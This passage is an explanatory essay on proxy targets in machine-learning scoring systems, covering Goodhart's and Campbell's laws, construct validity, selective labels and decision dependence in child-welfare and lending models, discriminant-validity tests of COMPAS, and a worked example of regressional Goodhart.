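# Proxy targets in applied machine learning: when a scoring system measures something other than what it is for

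## Maps, territories and the parts of a scoring system

In applied machine learning, a proxy is a quantity that people record in place of one they cannot record, or cannot record cheaply. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) lists some common examples: websites use clicks to measure what users like, school authorities use students' test scores to measure how effective teachers are, and cities use arrests to measure crime. Health systems similarly use a patient's past spending to judge how ill the patient is. A scoring system turns the recorded quantity into a number for each person, post or product, and somebody then uses that number to rank them or make decisions.

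Such systems can mislead in at least two ways. People may mistake a fact about the recorded quantity for a fact about the one they care about, which is the error they mean when they say that the map is not the territory. Or people may start to pursue the recorded quantity, and its connection with the one they care about breaks down, as Goodhart's law describes. Both sayings are older than modern machine learning, and the short forms people usually quote leave out the part a designer of scores most needs.

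### A school with forty tutoring places

Suppose a secondary school of 600 pupils has money to tutor 40 of them. It wants to tutor the pupils who need it, meaning those whose learning would improve most with a tutor. That need is the target, the quantity the scoring system exists to serve, whether or not anyone can record it. In this case nobody can, because even afterwards the school can't compare how the same pupil does with tutoring and without it.

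The school does have attendance registers, so it uses days absent as its proxy. An analyst uses the last three years of registers to train a model that predicts, from what the school knows about a pupil in September, how many days that pupil will miss by July. The number of days missed is the label, the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. Labels are usually proxies, as this one is. The model's output for a new pupil, say 14 days, is the score. The school sets the threshold at 12 days because about 40 pupils score above it, so the threshold is based on the budget and has nothing to do with learning. The decision is to give a tutor to each pupil above the threshold.

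The analyst will probably check the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and observed values of a stated outcome at each level of the score. The score is well calibrated if pupils with a score of 14 go on to miss about 14 days on average, pupils with a score of 3 miss about 3 days, and so on. This check covers only absence. Suppose one pupil misses 20 days for hospital treatment but keeps up with the textbook, while another attends every maths lesson but has understood none of them since fractions. Scores of 20 and 0 would predict their absences exactly, but the tutor would be sent to the first pupil when the second needs the help.

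Social scientists have a name for what the score lacks here. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept that its users say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied the idea to computational systems. Many of the quantities that interest social scientists are constructs, abstractions such as socioeconomic status that nobody observes directly, and a researcher needs a measurement model, a statistical model that links the construct to things one can observe. Jacobs and Wallach split construct validity into components, several of which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, sets out in a table. For the school they come to questions like these:

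- Does absence cover every relevant side of need? (content validity)
- Does it rise and fall with other measures of need, such as teachers' ratings? (convergent validity)
- Does it also vary with things that are not need, such as illness? (discriminant validity)
- Does it predict what need ought to predict, such as a failed exam? (predictive validity)
- Does it bear out what people already know, for instance that pupils who change school in mid-year tend to fall behind? (hypothesis validity)

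How well a proxy measures its target is a matter of degree and depends on the setting. Absence might be a decent measure of need in a school where most absence is truancy, but a poor one in a school beside a children's hospital, where more of it may be due to illness. This is separate from reliability, which means that repeating a measurement gives much the same result. A well-kept register can be reliable even if absence has nothing to do with learning.

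### Korzybski's maps and Box's models

The Polish engineer Alfred Korzybski compared language to maps in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1931 and again in his book *Science and Sanity* (1933). He gave the example of Paris, Dresden and Warsaw, which lie in that order from west to east. A traveller who trusts a map that puts Paris between Dresden and Warsaw will waste effort, and in a war, or when a patient urgently needs a doctor, the result could be a disaster. Korzybski wrote that no map is the territory, but that a correct one has "a similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness" (quoted in *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, an essay by a historian of maps). By structure he meant relations, such as the order of the cities.

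For anyone who builds scores, the clause about structure matters more than the famous one. The school has to check whether ranking pupils by days absent puts them in a similar order to ranking them by need for tutoring. The two are obviously different things, but that alone is not a criticism of the school. If the school uses a threshold, it doesn't need even a similar order throughout, because confusing the 200th pupil with the 300th does no harm as long as the right forty are above the line.

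The popular version of the saying omits this clause, so it is equally true of good maps and bad ones. S. I. Hayakawa, who popularized Korzybski's ideas, restated them in 1939 without the premise that a correct map shares the structure of its territory. According to the same essay, later commentators quoted Hayakawa's premises as Korzybski's.

People usually trace the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong to a 1976 paper. He later added that some are useful. In 1995 another statistician, David Cox, called the remark unhelpful because models simplify by nature. J. Michael Steele made the same complaint using city maps, arguing that leaving out the trees does not make a street map wrong. Box's defenders fairly answer that people do forget models' imperfections. But the remark concerns models that approximate the thing they are about, and a scoring system can also fail by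 approximating something else extremely well.

### Why more data cures only one kind of error

A model may be an inaccurate model of the right quantity or an accurate model of the wrong one, and a little arithmetic separates the two. Rank the 600 pupils three times: by score (*s*), by days they really go on to miss (*p*) and by need for tutoring (*t*). For any pupil,

*s* − *t* = (*s* − *p*) + (*p* − *t*).

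Suppose the pupil in hospital ranks 5th by score, 3rd by actual absence and 410th by need. The total error is −405 places, the sum of 2 from the model's error about absence and −407 from the difference between absence and need.

More registers help reduce the term (*s* − *p*). With ten years of them from every school in the country, the analyst could predict absence about as well as anyone can from the facts available in September. The term (*p* − *t*) would not change, because it does not depend on the model. To learn about that term, the school would need a different kind of data, such as reading and maths test results from a hundred pupils, which would give it information about need that registers do not contain.

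A model can become less useful as it gets better at predicting the proxy. Adding a calendar of hospital appointments to the model's inputs will improve its predictions of absence, but it will do so by finding more of the pupils who are ill but coping.

Thomas and Uminsky describe a case from work that Mullainathan and Obermeyer published in 2017. The researchers looked for the factors in a medical record that best predicted a future stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injury, a benign breast lump and colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records contained billing codes rather than strokes themselves, and a patient got the code only after having access to care, going to a doctor and receiving the right tests. On Thomas and Uminsky's account, the model was largely identifying people who use health care a lot. More records of the same kind would have made it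 better at identifying those people.

### Goodhart's law and its later wordings

So far nobody in the school has reacted to the score. Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy, is about what happens when people use a number to control something. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy as a way to control inflation. That amount can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had until then shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2015), an encyclopedia entry, the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen.

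At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart stated as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. An oil shock, a property boom and bust, and sharply varying interest rates would have damaged some of the relationships he observed anyway. The steadiest of several past relationships is also likely to have been steady partly by luck, so it could be expected to become less steady even if no bank or borrower had changed its behaviour.

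Goodhart's mechanism is nevertheless plausible, and it also underlies a more formal argument, the Lucas critique. When the authorities change how they control people, those people change their behavior, so a relationship estimated under the old regime may not hold under the new one. Goodhart adds that once the authorities have announced a goal, they have an incentive to show that they met it, and may overlook manipulation of the figures by the people they regulate.

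The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the British government's audits of universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". ("Target" here means a number that somebody has to hit. In the school example it means the need for tutoring, which is close to the opposite.) Goodhart seems content with the paraphrase and describes it as the same concept restated, but Davies objects in the essay *goodhart as epistemologist* that it turns a "statistical regularity" into a "measure". A regularity is a relationship between a quantity you can influence and one you care about, and that relationship is what collapses. Because the paraphrase mentions only one quantity, the law appears to condemn all numerical goals.

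Davies offers counterexamples to that broad reading. A thermostat measures temperature and also uses it as a target, yet temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is a very good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox is succeeding. Davies advises aiming at the thing you care about rather than something you believe is related to it. This is sound, but it assumes that the thing you care about can be counted. A health ministry counts reported infections, and a district officer who will lose his job over a bad figure can improve it by leaving cases unreported.

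The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated what is now called Campbell's law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented in Hungary in 1974. According to this law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to monitor. This goes further than Goodhart's law because it covers damage to the activity being measured as well as to the measure. One of Campbell's examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a force solves. Where forces were under pressure to raise it, burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, many of which they apparently had not committed. This raised the clearance rate but made justice worse.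 Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal".

### Measurement gap, proxy substitution and Goodhart effect

It helps to have separate names for three things that writers often run together under Goodhart's law, because each can occur without the others.

A measurement gap is the difference between proxy and target that exists before anyone reacts to the score. The pupil in hospital and the pupil lost in maths don't know about the scoring system, so the errors in their scores are part of this gap. The school can estimate the gap by measuring need more directly in a sample of pupils and comparing the results with their absences.

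Proxy substitution is the error of treating evidence about the proxy as if it were evidence about the target. The head teacher makes this error by telling the governors that the model finds pupils in need with 90% accuracy, although the 90% is its accuracy at predicting absence. The error may do little harm where the gap between proxy and target is small, and a more careful head could avoid it while using the same model in a school where the gap is large. Psychologists have studied why people make this error so readily.

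A Goodhart effect is a weakening or reversal of the link between proxy and target, caused by selecting on the proxy or pursuing it. Parents hear that twelve days of absence bring a free tutor, and the most ambitious, whose children are mostly doing well, start keeping their children at home on Fridays. Absence now partly measures parental ambition. Optimisation pressure is how hard a proxy is pursued, whether through people's efforts, selection or the training of a model. A Goodhart effect can occur without cheating. If the school had five places instead of forty, it would choose from the pupils with the highest absence figures, who may almost all have long illnesses. Among those pupils, the link between absence and need could vanish, although it holds well enough across the school. Mathematicians distinguish several such mechanisms.

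To find out whether parents have changed their behaviour, the school needs figures from before and after they learned the rule. A single comparison of absence with need cannot show how much of the mismatch existed before they learned it. The original mismatch and the change in behaviour also need different remedies, because a better label narrows the gap between absence and need but may leave parents with the same reason to game the system.

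### Targets that the score helps to create

All of this assumes a territory, a need for tutoring that exists whether or not anybody measures it. That assumption is doubtful for some targets, such as creditworthiness. A lender who sees a low score refuses the loan or charges more interest, and higher interest makes default more likely, so the borrower's creditworthiness depends in part on the score. One may object that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the score matches the borrower's real creditworthiness. The philosopher Jean Baudrillard took this idea to its extreme when he wrote that the map now precedes the territory.

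Private contractors used something like this argument to defend themselves in a Texarkana experiment, which Campbell also discusses. They taught undereducated children and were paid according to the children's gains on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Most people rightly found this scandalous. The programme existed so that the children would learn more, and anyone could check whether they had, for example by giving them questions they had not seen.

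A critic can check a credit score in a similar way. A lender wants its money back and can see whether borrowers repay. A regulator may want ordinary terms offered to people who would repay on those terms. This is harder to check because nobody sees whether refused applicants would have repaid, though a lender could find out by accepting some of them at random. So a score can be criticized even without an independent territory to compare it with. The objection does show that somebody must state a purpose before the check can be made, and purposes conflict. If a credit score serves the lender's purpose well but the regulator's badly, there is no single answer to whether it is a good score.

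### Why people use proxies anyway

The school may still be right to use absence. The registers already cover every pupil, whereas testing all 600 would take up teaching time. The school could ask teachers who needs help, but a teacher's impression is also a proxy, and the gap between impression and need is harder to examine if nobody has written the impressions down. Davies argues more generally that somebody has to take measurements unless an organisation is small enough for its manager to keep all of it in mind, and that some of those measurements will prompt a closer look when they stray too far from the norm.

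Thomas and Uminsky's paper mostly catalogues metrics that did damage, but they do not want to abandon metrics, since people can use data to test hunches that would otherwise go unexamined. They recommend using several metrics together, adding qualitative accounts, and involving the people affected by the decisions. Campbell also assumed that several imperfect indicators would be safer than one, although he noted that Ridgeway, an earlier writer on performance measures, doubted it.

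How good a proxy has to be depends on what people do with it. Suppose a school uses absence figures to decide which pupils get a tutor. A pupil who gets one without needing it loses a few hours, and another pupil misses out on the place, but a teacher can correct the mistake at half-term if the school allows exceptions. If the school used the same figures to fine parents, it would need much better evidence that absence meant what the school assumed, and it would give every family a reason to change the figures.

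## How a recorded outcome differs from the quantity that matters

Child-welfare hotlines face a harder version of the school's problem. Neighbours, teachers and relatives ring to report concerns about a child, and a call worker either screens the call in, which opens an investigation, or screens it out. American agencies field more than four million such calls a year, and some give the worker a risk score that a model computes from county records. The worker wants to know how likely the child is to come to harm if nobody investigates, but no database contains that information.

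The agency records some of what happened afterwards, such as whether anyone called again about the same child. Even if no family has heard of the score and no worker has changed her habits because of it, the recorded outcome can differ from the risk of harm for four reasons. The records contain errors, some outcomes come to light only after one kind of decision, earlier decisions changed the outcomes, and every recorded outcome leaves out part of what the worker cares about.

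Researchers often call the recorded outcome "ground truth" and use it to grade human experts as well as models. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) object in *Ground(less) Truth* that the experts usually have a different goal. For example, a call worker who screens in an alarming call will seem to have made a mistake if no second report follows, even though her decision may have prevented the harm. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on people working with predictive models and found that only a small fraction examined problems of this kind.

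### Records that err more for some families than for others

One possible label for a hotline model is re-referral, meaning another call about the same child within, say, six months. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a noisy proxy. A second call may come when the child has suffered no harm, and a child may suffer neglect that nobody reports.

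Noise in the records need not do much damage if it affects all families equally. Suppose people report half of all harmed children, in poor and wealthy families alike, and make no false reports. The recorded rate is half the true rate for everyone, so families stay in the right order. Now suppose people report 80% of harmed children in poor families, who see more officials, and 40% in wealthy ones. A poor family with a 20% risk of harm gets a recorded rate of 16%, while a wealthy family with a 30% risk gets 12%. A model that predicts the recorded rates perfectly will wrongly rank the poor family as the higher risk.

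The direction of the error in this example is realistic. According to Coston and colleagues, families of colour and families with little money are the subject of more repeat calls than other families with the same underlying risk. Arrests have a similar weakness as a measure of crime, and so does spending as a measure of illness.

If the agency knew the two reporting rates, it could correct for them by dividing 16% by 0.8 and 12% by 0.4. But it can't learn those rates from its records alone. It has to find out about harm that nobody reported, perhaps through a confidential survey or a medical examination of a random sample of children.

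### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

An agency that distrusts repeat calls as a label could use a more serious outcome, such as whether it later removed the child from home. It would then have to leave out many cases, because a removal follows an investigation, and nobody investigated the calls that workers screened out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Similarly, a lender sees defaults only among people it lent to, and a hospital has test results only for patients whose doctor ordered the test.

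Suppose 1,000 people with irregular incomes apply to a bank for loans. A loan officer approves the 100 whose habits she knows from years of dealing with them, and 95 of them repay. The bank's records show a default rate of 5% for people with irregular incomes, so a model trained on those records will recommend lending to the other 900. Testing the model on held-out records will not expose the mistake, because those records come from the same 100 people.

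The same selection can hide unfairness. Coston and colleagues report that in lending data, gaps in predictive performance between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

One statistical remedy is to reweight the approved applicants to resemble the full pool, which works if the records contain everything that influenced both approval and repayment. It would fail here because what the officer knew about her customers is not in the file. Another is to look for something that affects approval but not repayment, such as an applicant's chance assignment to a lenient officer.

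Neither remedy helps where experts always make the same decision, because there are then no outcomes for the alternative. For such cases, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose learning from the experts' decisions. Only one worker handles each call, so nobody can directly observe whether workers agree. Their method trains a model to predict the workers' decisions, then estimates how much each worker's past decisions influenced a given prediction. If the prediction is confident and rests on many workers, they infer agreement and use the workers' decision as the label. Otherwise, they keep the recorded outcome. However, experts can agree because they share a prejudice, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge, and the data alone cannot show whether they do.

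### Outcomes that earlier decisions changed

Re-referral avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because anyone can call about a family again whether or not the agency investigated. But an investigation may bring the family help, which may prevent the next call. This problem is called decision dependence. Every family has a recorded outcome, but for some families it followed a different decision from the one the worker is asking about.

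Some notation makes the problem exact. Let *X* be what the records contain about a family before the decision. Let *T* be 1 if the agency helped the family and 0 if it did not, and let *Y* be the recorded outcome, with 1 for harm. Write *Y*(0) for what would happen to the family without help and *Y*(1) for what would happen with it. Nobody ever sees both. An ordinary model trained on all the records estimates

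E[*Y* | *X*],

the average recorded outcome among families with features *X*, under whatever mixture of decisions the agency happened to make. The worker needs

E[*Y*(0) | *X*],

the average outcome that the same families would have had if the agency had left them all alone.

Suppose 100 families have files that mention addiction, and each has a 60% risk of harm to a child if the agency does nothing. The agency helps 80 of them, which lowers their risk to 10%. Eight children in those 80 families come to harm, as do 12 in the other 20. Another 100 families have files that mention only missed school. Their risk is 25%, and the agency helps none of them.

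| Files mention | Risk if left alone | Families helped | Recorded rate of harm | Rate among families not helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 60% | 80 of 100 | 20% | 60% |
| Missed school | 25% | 0 of 100 | 25% | 25% |

The model ranks families with an addiction on file as less risky than families without one, although they would be in more danger without help. The ranking is statistically correct, since these families did come to harm less often. But that was because somebody helped them, and an agency that followed the score would stop helping them.

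The last column of the table suggests a repair, which is to train the model only on families that got no help. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, set out why it works, in two steps:

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y*(0) | *X*, *T* = 0] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0].

The first equality requires that, among families with the same *X*, those who got help and those who did not would have fared equally well without it. Statisticians call this ignorability or exchangeability. The second requires that the recorded outcome of a family without help is its *Y*(0), which would fail if, say, helping one household also changed what happened next door. There must also be some families without help at every value of *X* for which the agency wants a prediction, or there is nothing to learn from. (Language models that write such analyses do not reliably make this repair unless the prompt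 guides them to it.)

This estimate depends on ignorability, which may not hold. Suppose workers could tell from the phone call which of the families with an addiction on file were in most trouble, and helped those. The 80 families they helped might then have had a 70% risk without help and the other 20 a 20% risk, which still averages 60% over the hundred. Training on the 20 gives an estimate of 20%, below the 25% for families with missed school, so the ranking is wrong again. No check on the records can rule out this kind of selection.

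In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) tested the correction on more than 30,000 hotline calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The outcome was re-referral within six months. They considered ignorability plausible because the data include most of the information workers use to decide, including the workers' own ratings of risk and danger. They trained one model on all the calls and another only on the calls workers had screened out.

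Comparing the two models is awkward, because nobody knows how the investigated families would have fared alone. Coston and colleagues used a doubly robust estimate, in which each family contributes

*s*(*X*) + (1 − *T*) / (1 − *π*(*X*)) × (*Y* − *s*(*X*)).

Here *s*(*X*) is the family's estimated risk without help, and *π*(*X*) is the share of similar families that got help. For families with an addiction on file, that share is 0.8, so each family without help counts five times in the correction. Suppose *s*(*X*) is 50%, which is too low. At that rate, 10 children would be harmed among the 20 families without help, but the records show 12. The 2 additional children count five times each, which adds 10 to the 50 and gives the correct figure of 60 per hundred. The method gives the right answer in large samples if either *s* or *π* is right, hence its name, but it still depends on ignorability.

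The model trained on all calls looked better than the one trained on screened-out calls when judged by recorded outcomes, but the doubly robust estimate indicated that it was worse and underestimated risk. Coston and colleagues also compared the scores with what social workers did later. One would expect the highest scores among children the agency removed from home and the lowest among those whose calls it screened out. The model trained on screened-out calls showed that pattern, but the model trained on all calls rated more cases as high-risk among the screened-out calls than in any other group.

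If the agency had used the ordinary model to screen in the riskiest half of calls, it would have screened out nearly half of the children it in fact removed from home. The other model would have screened out 27% of them. The ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48 for predicting removal, and the other had 0.62. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) This check assumes that social workers are good judges of risk, but it agrees with the doubly robust estimate and doesn't depend on the same statistics.

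Decision dependence can also make a good model look unfair. Coston and colleagues imagine a class in which every pupil who gets a tutor passes the exam, but the tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. If a model perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor, some of the boys it flags will pass because they were tutored. An auditor who uses the exam results will count those boys as false alarms and find no false alarms among the girls.

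The decision can move the proxy and the target in opposite directions. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a treatment programme can raise a patient's medical costs while improving the patient's health. If a model used costs as a proxy for health, its score would show the improvement as a decline. This problem doesn't arise when the decision can't affect the target, such as the number of calories in a photographed meal.

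### What the label leaves out

Even if the agency had perfect records and had never helped anybody, a label would cover only part of what the call worker is trying to prevent. She has to consider both immediate danger and long-term neglect, and a model built to predict one may do badly on the two together. Economists call this omitted payoff bias.

Removal from home is a narrow label for risk to a child. It marks serious cases, but in many others the child is at risk and the right response is to support the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues found hotline cases that workers were treating as high-risk although a model trained to predict removal did not reflect that risk. If workers shifted towards the model's criterion, they would overlook children whom an intervention short of removal could have protected. They would also mostly investigate families they were going to separate, and parents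 might come to see the agency as an enemy. Using workers' decisions as labels, where the workers seemed to agree, significantly improved the model's precision on the cases it had missed.

The agency could combine several labels into one. It would then have to choose a weight for each, and statistics can't determine how many months of neglect are as bad as one broken arm.

A label also covers only a limited period. Re-referral within six months catches a parent who hits a child again in the spring, but not neglect that becomes visible only when the child starts school. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the short-term outcomes an organisation can measure from the longer-term ones its policies are meant to achieve, and lists delayed outcomes among the things developers tend to overlook when they focus on accuracy.

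Lengthening the window only partly solves the problem. To measure a five-year outcome, the agency needs data on families who came to its attention at least five years ago, when the population and the services may have been different. Many of those families will also have received help during the five years, so a longer window makes the outcome depend more on decisions about who gets help.

### Good predictions and bad measurements

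Developers often overlook these problems, perhaps partly because of how they describe the task. Philosophers of science use the term "predictive reframing" for turning a question about how much of something there is into a question about what value would appear in a dataset.

Poverty in Africa is the standard example. Aid agencies need to know where poor people live, but household surveys can be more than ten years apart, so researchers train models to estimate the missing figures from satellite images or phone records. In 2015 Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues did this for Rwanda, using records from a mobile network with a near-monopoly. Their model predicted a wealth index, a weighted sum of answers to eight questions in a phone survey. The questions covered household size, the number of children, whether the household had electricity, and whether the respondent owned a refrigerator, radio,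 television, bicycle or motor scooter.

The philosophical objection to such work is that it judges a model by how well it agrees with an index and assumes the index is sound. The evaluation does not test whether eight answers about possessions and family size capture poverty well enough to guide aid, which was the original problem. A model may therefore predict the index accurately but measure poverty badly. The papers' titles describe the task as predicting poverty, so a minister who reads only the title will think the model predicts poverty itself rather than the index.

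Even if machine-learning researchers reproduce the index well and economists separately confirm that the index is sound, the model may still measure poverty poorly. Suppose the model's output has a correlation of 0.8 with the index, and the index has a correlation of 0.8 with real poverty. The correlation between the output and real poverty could then be anywhere from 0.28 to 1, depending on whether the model departs from the index at random, where the index was right, or where it was wrong. At the top of that range, the model measures poverty better than the index it was trained on, but testing it against the index counts every improvement as an error.

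The proposed alternative is to treat the model as a measuring instrument. A watchmaker sets a watch by a reference clock, but people then use the watch to tell the time, not to predict the reference clock, and they complain if it is wrong. Developers who thought of their models this way would have to defend them as measures of poverty. It seems right to hold them responsible for that, though the comparison makes poverty indices look more reliable than they are. Physicists agree on what a second is, whereas economists still dispute which measures of poverty are valid, and calling a model an instrument does not give developers a better reference to set it by.

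If models are instruments, they can also be checked for agreement with each other. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, calls this kind of agreement measurement stability. A measurement is stable if every model that the same training procedure could legitimately have produced gives the same reading for the same observations, wherever the quantity keeps its meaning. To show that passing ordinary tests doesn't guarantee stability, Žliobaitė trained two simple linear models to infer air temperature from partly different sets of sensors. On data from a later period, the two models had similar average errors and calibration, and adding noise to the inputs degraded them at a similar rate. Yet the difference between their readings varied systematically with the true temperature.

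The demonstration used only two models and one dataset. An engineer with a thermometer could have found the problem by plotting each model's error against temperature, and two models with tiny errors could not have disagreed by much. Comparing models is more useful for things like poverty or need, which cannot be measured directly, because it may be one of the few checks available. Disagreement is then a warning that the output depends on an arbitrary choice of model. Agreement proves much less, because ten models of school absence may agree to the day and still all miss a pupil who attends every lesson without understanding any of it.

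### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong thing

Many of these problems can come to light before anyone builds a model. Coston and colleagues (2022) argue that an agency has to establish that a system is valid, meaning that it does what its makers claim, before it can usefully discuss whether the system is fair. They group threats to validity by whether the problem lies in the inputs, the people in the data or the outcome. Using faces to predict criminality is an example of a problem with the inputs. Selective labels are a problem with which people are in the data, and most of the other problems described so far lie in the outcome.

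Coston and colleagues suggest that the agency first write down what it would ask an oracle that knew the future, for example whether this child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. They suggest it then list the outcomes it has on record and identify the families for whom the record is likely to differ from the oracle's answer. They only outline this procedure, and leave it to later work to develop the detailed questions with the people who would use them.

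Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims but used inaccurate claims as its label, so a claimant who misunderstood a form counted the same as one who lied. Investigators later found that the algorithm made more errors for some groups, defined by age, disability and other characteristics. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test for one kind of failure, in which a score predicts something it should not, such as age or race. The tester names one or more permitted outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the target, and one forbidden outcome.

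1. Set aside part of the data and use it to calibrate the score separately to each outcome. This means fitting a curve that turns a score of, say, 7 into a probability of re-arrest, and another curve that turns the same 7 into a probability of being under 25.
2. On the remaining data, compute a loss for each person and each outcome. One common choice is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to what turned out to be true. A probability of 0.8 for the truth costs 0.22, and a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61.
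3. Compare the losses. The score has discriminant validity, in Coston's definition, only if its expected loss on the forbidden outcome is higher than on every permitted one.
4. Work out whether the difference could be chance. With one permitted outcome, the tester checks whether the forbidden loss minus the permitted loss tends to be above zero. With several, she ranks the losses for each person, averages the rank of the forbidden outcome, and compares that average with what she gets by shuffling the outcomes within each person.

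A score is assumed to fail unless there is strong evidence that it passes. A score that fails may be predicting the forbidden outcome, or the sample may be too small to tell. When there are several permitted outcomes, the procedure is slightly looser than the definition, because an average rank can be high even if the forbidden outcome is easier to predict than one of the permitted ones.

Coston applied the test to a law school admissions model that used applicants' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year law school grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed when the forbidden outcome was race (coded as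 white or non-white), which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people.

A version that its developers had trained to hide race did not pass either. It would have passed without the calibration in step 1, and its raw scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with any permitted outcome. Calibration revealed information about race that the raw scores had obscured.

Coston intends the separate calibration to remove the effect of how common each outcome is, but in the race result it doesn't seem to do so fully. In this dataset, 93% of people are white. After calibration, a score with no information about race would give everyone a 93% probability of being white, for an average log loss of about 0.25. A score with no information about first-year grades, which are split evenly at the median, would have an average log loss of 0.69. Race, the forbidden outcome, would therefore have a much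 lower loss even if the score contained no information about either outcome.

In the same paper, the model again did not pass when the forbidden outcome was high family income, although its AUC for income was only 0.54, little better than guessing. Its loss was lower on income than on grades for 92% of applicants. About 8% of applicants had high family incomes, so we would expect roughly the same 92% from a score that contained no information about income.

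This objection refutes the concern about income but not the one about race, which rests on AUC, a measure that does not depend on how common an outcome is. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race, against 0.63 for first-year grades, 0.65 for final grades and 0.76 for the bar exam. It separated white from non-white applicants better than it separated good law students from weaker ones.

Coston's other case was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, with data from Broward County, Florida. The permitted outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the forbidden ones were being under 25 and being Black. The score failed both tests. It failed by a wide margin for age, although under-25s are a minority in the data and the same doubt about base rates applies. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 set to account for two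 tests. It would have passed a single test at the usual 5% level. The AUCs were 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race, so the score distinguished young defendants from older ones almost as well as it distinguished defendants who were re-arrested from those who were not.

Even if COMPAS had passed the test, that would not have shown that it predicts crime. The test compares a score with recorded outcomes, so a pass would show only that the score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race or youth, and re-arrest could still be a poor measure of offending. The school's model of absence would very probably pass if absence were the permitted outcome and gender the forbidden one, but the head would learn nothing from that about who needs a tutor.

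Passing the test also rules out only the forbidden outcomes that someone thought to name. If the school never tests for illness, it will not find out that its model mostly predicts illness. The test does not by itself fix selective labels or decision dependence. The COMPAS data still cover only defendants who were free to reoffend, and a law student's grades still depend partly on which school admitted her.

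## What mathematics says about maximising a proxy

A school that gives tutors to the forty pupils with the most absences may reach needier pupils than it would by drawing lots, but less needy ones than it hoped. In other cases, pursuing the proxy does harm, and the school would do better to draw lots or change nothing. The outcome depends on how the proxy differs from the target and how hard the school pursues the proxy.

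### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures by what weakens the link between proxy and target.

The regressional mechanism is statistical noise. Suppose a publisher ranks manuscripts by one reader's marks. The manuscripts at the top are mostly good, but some got there because the reader was in a generous mood, so on average the top manuscripts are worse than their marks suggest.

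The extremal mechanism appears when selection reaches values that nobody had seen when they worked out what the proxy meant. A video site may find that people who watch for twenty minutes enjoyed themselves more than people who left after two, but a nine-hour session probably means the viewer fell asleep with autoplay on. In this example, the relationship between watch time and enjoyment changes at the extreme. In other cases the relationship is the same everywhere, but the analyst fitted a straight line to a curve that looked straight over the usual range.

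The causal mechanism operates only when somebody intervenes. Suppose a hospital notices that patients who go home sooner recover better, so it scores its wards by length of stay. The wards then send everybody home a day early, but nobody recovers any faster, because early discharge was a sign of recovery rather than a cause of it. Manheim and Garrabrant also give a subtler example, in which pupils' marks on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in that skill, marks on one test will predict marks on the other less well.

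The adversarial mechanism involves other people with their own goals. For example, if a website ranks plumbers by customer ratings, a bad plumber might ask his cousins to rate him highly. Such people can also exploit any of the other mechanisms, for instance by finding the range where the score is least accurate.

These mechanisms often occur together, but they call for different remedies. Keeping the formula secret may stop the plumber, but it doesn't help the publisher, because manuscripts don't change in response to being ranked.

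### What the top 1% of a noisy score is worth

The regressional case is easy to work out exactly. Write the proxy as the target plus an error,

*p* = *t* + *e*,

and suppose that *t* and *e* are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add, so *p* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. Its correlation with the target is 0.71.

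The top 1% of a standard normal distribution average 2.67. The proxy has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the top 1% by proxy average 1.41 × 2.67 = 3.77 on the proxy. Target and error have equal variance, so each contributes half of that, and the selected candidates average only 1.88 on the target, compared with 2.67 if they were selected on the target itself.

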